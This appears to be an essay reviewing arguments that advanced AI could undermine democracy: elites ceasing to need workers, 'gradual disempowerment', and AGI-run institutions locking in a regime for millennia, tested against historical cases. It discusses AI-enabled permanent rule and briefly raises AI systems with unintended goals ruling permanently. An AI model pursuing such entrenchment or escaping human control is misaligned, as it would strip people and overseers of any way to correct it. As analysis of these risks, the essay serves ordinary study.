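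One reader objected that Garfinkel had given examples without counting how often such trends reverse. The reader pointed out that "often" could mean 5% of a very large number, and would have stayed closer to 50% until somebody checked. Garfinkel welcomed the objection and suggested a rough database of every trend that historians of a well-documented time and place think worth mentioning. For the late Roman Empire, it would include the rise of Christianity and the much shorter-lived worship of the sun god Sol Invictus. He warned that historians may overlook short-lived trends, especially in older periods. That would make trends look more durable than they were, as Kerr's list did for universities.

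The third premise builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to avoid revolution. A government can divide a large estate among peasants fairly easily, but it can't divide a car factory without disrupting production. The factory's owner can also threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists gain from tax-funded schools because they need educated workers. Crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains make unrest more dangerous. Garfinkel cautioned that this theory leaves many historical cases unexplained and ignores culture.

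If machines did every job better and more cheaply, strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer put pressure on employers and governments. Governments could use machines to suppress protests, and educating the public would no longer make owners richer. Owners would also have more to fear from voters, because many people would depend on welfare payments and taxing investment income would disrupt production less than breaking up factories. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in these conditions, though he doesn't think anyone can predict the outcome confidently.

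*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and reaches a similar conclusion, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger to elites. The farm labourers in England's Swing riots had few guns, yet Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots moved votes towards reform.

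Von Knebel gives more weight to governments' need for armies. Most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and higher taxes. Britain's 1918 reform fits this pattern. On this account, autonomous weapons would threaten democracy more directly than office software would. AI might also help a future dictatorship process enough information to run an economy well. Soviet planners could not do this, which gave democracies an advantage that helped them last.

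He also considers that autonomous weapons might spread beyond governments. Elites might then have to appease the public again, but terrorists would have the weapons too. He admits that democracy is recent, so researchers have few cases to study and many possible causes to separate.

### Institutions that keep only their form

A democracy could also lose its function without anyone abolishing it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors called this "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts a sudden loss of control to AI with their scenario, in which people lose influence step by step as AI outperforms human experts in one field after another.

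*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people can steer the economy and culture because they take part in them, so they lose influence as AI replaces them. A company that replaces its employees with AI loses people who could object to a harmful decision. A government that raises its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens can earn a living. People could start losing influence before AI works alone, because those with AI assistants might outcompete those without them, even if the assisted work reflected human values less well.

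*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority but automated systems make the real decisions. Voters would be in roughly the position of the British monarch, whose assent to bills is now a formality. Each time officials skip public debate because it is slow, people move closer to that state by losing some of the skill and standing they would need to challenge the next decision.

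*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counters that people can depend on a system without losing control of it, because they routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Airline passengers depend on a pilot, for example, but a regulator can still ground the airline. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it.

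Others argue that people without jobs could still own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them. This would work as long as courts protected small shareholders and governments obeyed voters. But Kulveit argues that governments would have less reason to protect those shareholders or obey voters, so shares and taxes wouldn't be enough on their own.

Trustworthy AI advisers might also warn people that they were losing influence. Such warnings would help most where people could act on their own. A citizen who learned that the government needed drastic reform would still have to persuade millions of others.

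Another reply is that people have less control now than the argument implies. Even in a democracy, a majority can't simply order a company to close a particular data centre, because the law protects its owner.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If AI badly damaged the economy or the state, there might be less money and political support for building more of it.

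Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that criticises the argument, accepts one of its main points, that cultures have until now had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. That constraint would disappear if human labour became obsolete. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that people often accept the economic premise but avoid its implications for governments and culture, perhaps by asking whether machines will really outcompete humans at massage. That complaint may be fair, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

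### When elites no longer need anyone

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a much worse outcome, which he presents as an unlikely extreme and not a forecast. He argues that social classes have always depended on one another. Medieval lords specialised in fighting and needed peasants to grow their food, and stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. Industrialists needed workers and managers.

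Advanced robots could end this dependence. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners, and the state taxes much of this activity. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its house. The state would then have no sales to tax, and the family would have no reason to care about public schools or hospitals.

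Carvalho sees the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies as the closest precedent. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and fishing. Many communities lost skills they had practised for thousands of years, along with the adults who could have taught them. He fears that competition from AI could cause a similar loss of ability. If AI improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%, fewer students will learn programming, so the next generation will be easier to replace.

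The comparison is limited because colonial governments used force, whereas Carvalho's process can begin with a student's choice of subject. It also fits some colonies better than others. Spain's government in Peru wanted labour for its mines, but settlers in Australia mostly wanted land, so the people already living there had less to bargain with. Their case is closer to the one Carvalho fears.

### Why rich democracies might survive

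Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more optimistic about rich countries. He distinguishes full automation, in which nobody works, from "quasi-automation", in which firms still need highly skilled people. In 2021 he thought quasi-automation was more likely. AI should help democracy in rich countries by raising average incomes, but harm it by increasing inequality.

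Boix counted 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500 (in 1996 dollars), a third in those between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in those above $10,000. He also expects elections to correct some of the damage, because politicians who ignore displaced workers risk losing their seats.

This correction works only if the shock is not too large or sudden and politicians answer to voters more than to donors. In American federal elections, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of campaign contributions until the early 1990s but 40% in 2012.

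Boix is more worried about poorer countries. Many of them use cheap labour to attract factories, and robots would remove that advantage. Companies might move production back to rich countries, leaving poorer ones with slower growth and less money to help people who lose their jobs.

The $10,000 threshold may already be out of date, since some political scientists no longer class Hungary as a democracy. A bigger problem is that every rich democracy so far has needed workers. If wealth protects democracy partly because rich economies depend on educated people, that protection might end once those economies no longer need them. Boix himself notes that AI companies with few employees may resist paying for everyone else's education.

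He also expects AI wealth to be easy to move abroad, which would limit how heavily voters could tax it and make its owners more willing to tolerate democracy. Von Knebel considers a comparison with oil, which can't move and has helped dictatorships stay rich. Both could be partly right, because a company can copy its software to another country but can't easily move a data centre.

### How a regime could become permanent

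Automation might make other institutions far more durable than any in the industrial record. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

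Its founders would first have to preserve their goals exactly. They could store an AI system that understood the goals, keep several copies and compare them. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage and a computer uses the version most copies share. The chance of a wrong result is then about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if one accident can't damage several copies, so the founders would have to keep them in different places.

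AI systems would then do the work of officials, judges and soldiers. Since these systems might change as they learned, the institution could restart the original version and have it check their decisions. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons why governments have changed or fallen in the past, and how AI might remove each.

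| Past cause of change | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed policy in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine could end ageing, and AI officials would not age |
| Technological and social change | Printing helped Protestantism spread | People might eventually run out of major inventions, or one group might be too dominant for new ones to threaten it |
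| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

The importance of ageing is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

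Sandberg's figure may understate how much ageing matters to a ruler who has already dealt with other threats. If each of the four causes has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime lasts about 25 years on average. Removing one cause raises this to 33 years, removing two to 50, and removing three to 100, while removing all four lets the regime last indefinitely.

The same arithmetic shows how demanding lock-in is. With just one cause left, the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is

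0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. Between 1816 and 1945, the average state's risk was about one in 200.

Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly confident that such an institution could preserve information and defeat challengers. They are less sure that anyone can make AI pursue the intended goals and keep pursuing them as it learns. A very cautious regime could halt philosophy and technological progress to avoid situations its founders hadn't foreseen, but it might then lack the technology to survive a later disaster. If people never learn to control AI, AI systems with other goals may rule permanently instead.

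Automation could therefore help someone end a democracy and make its replacement very hard to remove. It could also protect a democracy, since founders could use it to preserve human rights or the requirement to hold elections.

### From feasible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly discusses what people could do with AGI and leaves open whether they would. MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have permanent effects. He expects rapid AI progress to give one country or alliance a decisive lead, and he expects its leaders to want protection from the upheaval that follows. Longer lives would give them another reason to hold on to power.

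He adds that rulers might be able to design successors who shared their values. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never abandon a religion or party. Even without a world government, defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another.

Rulers wouldn't need all of these abilities at the start. A government could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

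Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government has a 10% chance of failing at every stage, it has only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, though these would cover more than 10,000 years. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never failing is about 81%. The government must therefore make each stage safer than the last, in addition to holding power for longer.

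An obvious objection is that societies have always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it, and nobody has observed a society run out of important changes to make.

MacAskill also gives examples of rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs. The Catholic Church eliminated Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France, after a crusade that killed about 200,000 people. But Mary I's restoration of Catholicism in England barely outlasted her death in 1558, and a Vietnamese invasion removed Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in 1979, less than four years after they took power. These cases show that rulers often want lock-in, but not that they can achieve it. MacAskill can reply that AI might remove the threats of death and invasion.

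### Which premises history can test

No past government has had an army without soldiers or an economy without workers, so history can't show directly how likely any of these outcomes is, but it can test some of the assumptions behind them.

Elites' need for labour seems to give workers political power only if the workers can also leave, organise or vote. American planters and Russian nobles depended heavily on slaves and serfs, yet they used force instead of sharing power, and American slavery expanded when British mills needed more cotton. This suggests that automation would remove just one of several things that protected workers.

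Another assumption is that governments neglect people whose work they don't need. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, cites oil states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, and claims most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide extensive public services, though their citizens can't vote them out. Venezuela had elected governments for decades, then lost its democracy and much of its prosperity. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Oil wealth has therefore accompanied different outcomes, and none of these states stopped needing people altogether.

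Japan's samurai, whom Carvalho mentions as a milder example than colonialism, are a closer test of what happens to a group whose skills become obsolete. Once conscripts with modern rifles could defeat them, the government had little need for a hereditary class of warriors. By 1876, eight years after the shogunate fell, it had introduced conscription, ended the samurai's stipends and banned most of them from wearing swords in public. But former samurai led that government, and many others became officials, teachers or police officers. If AI could do those jobs too, the people it replaced might have no comparable jobs to move into.
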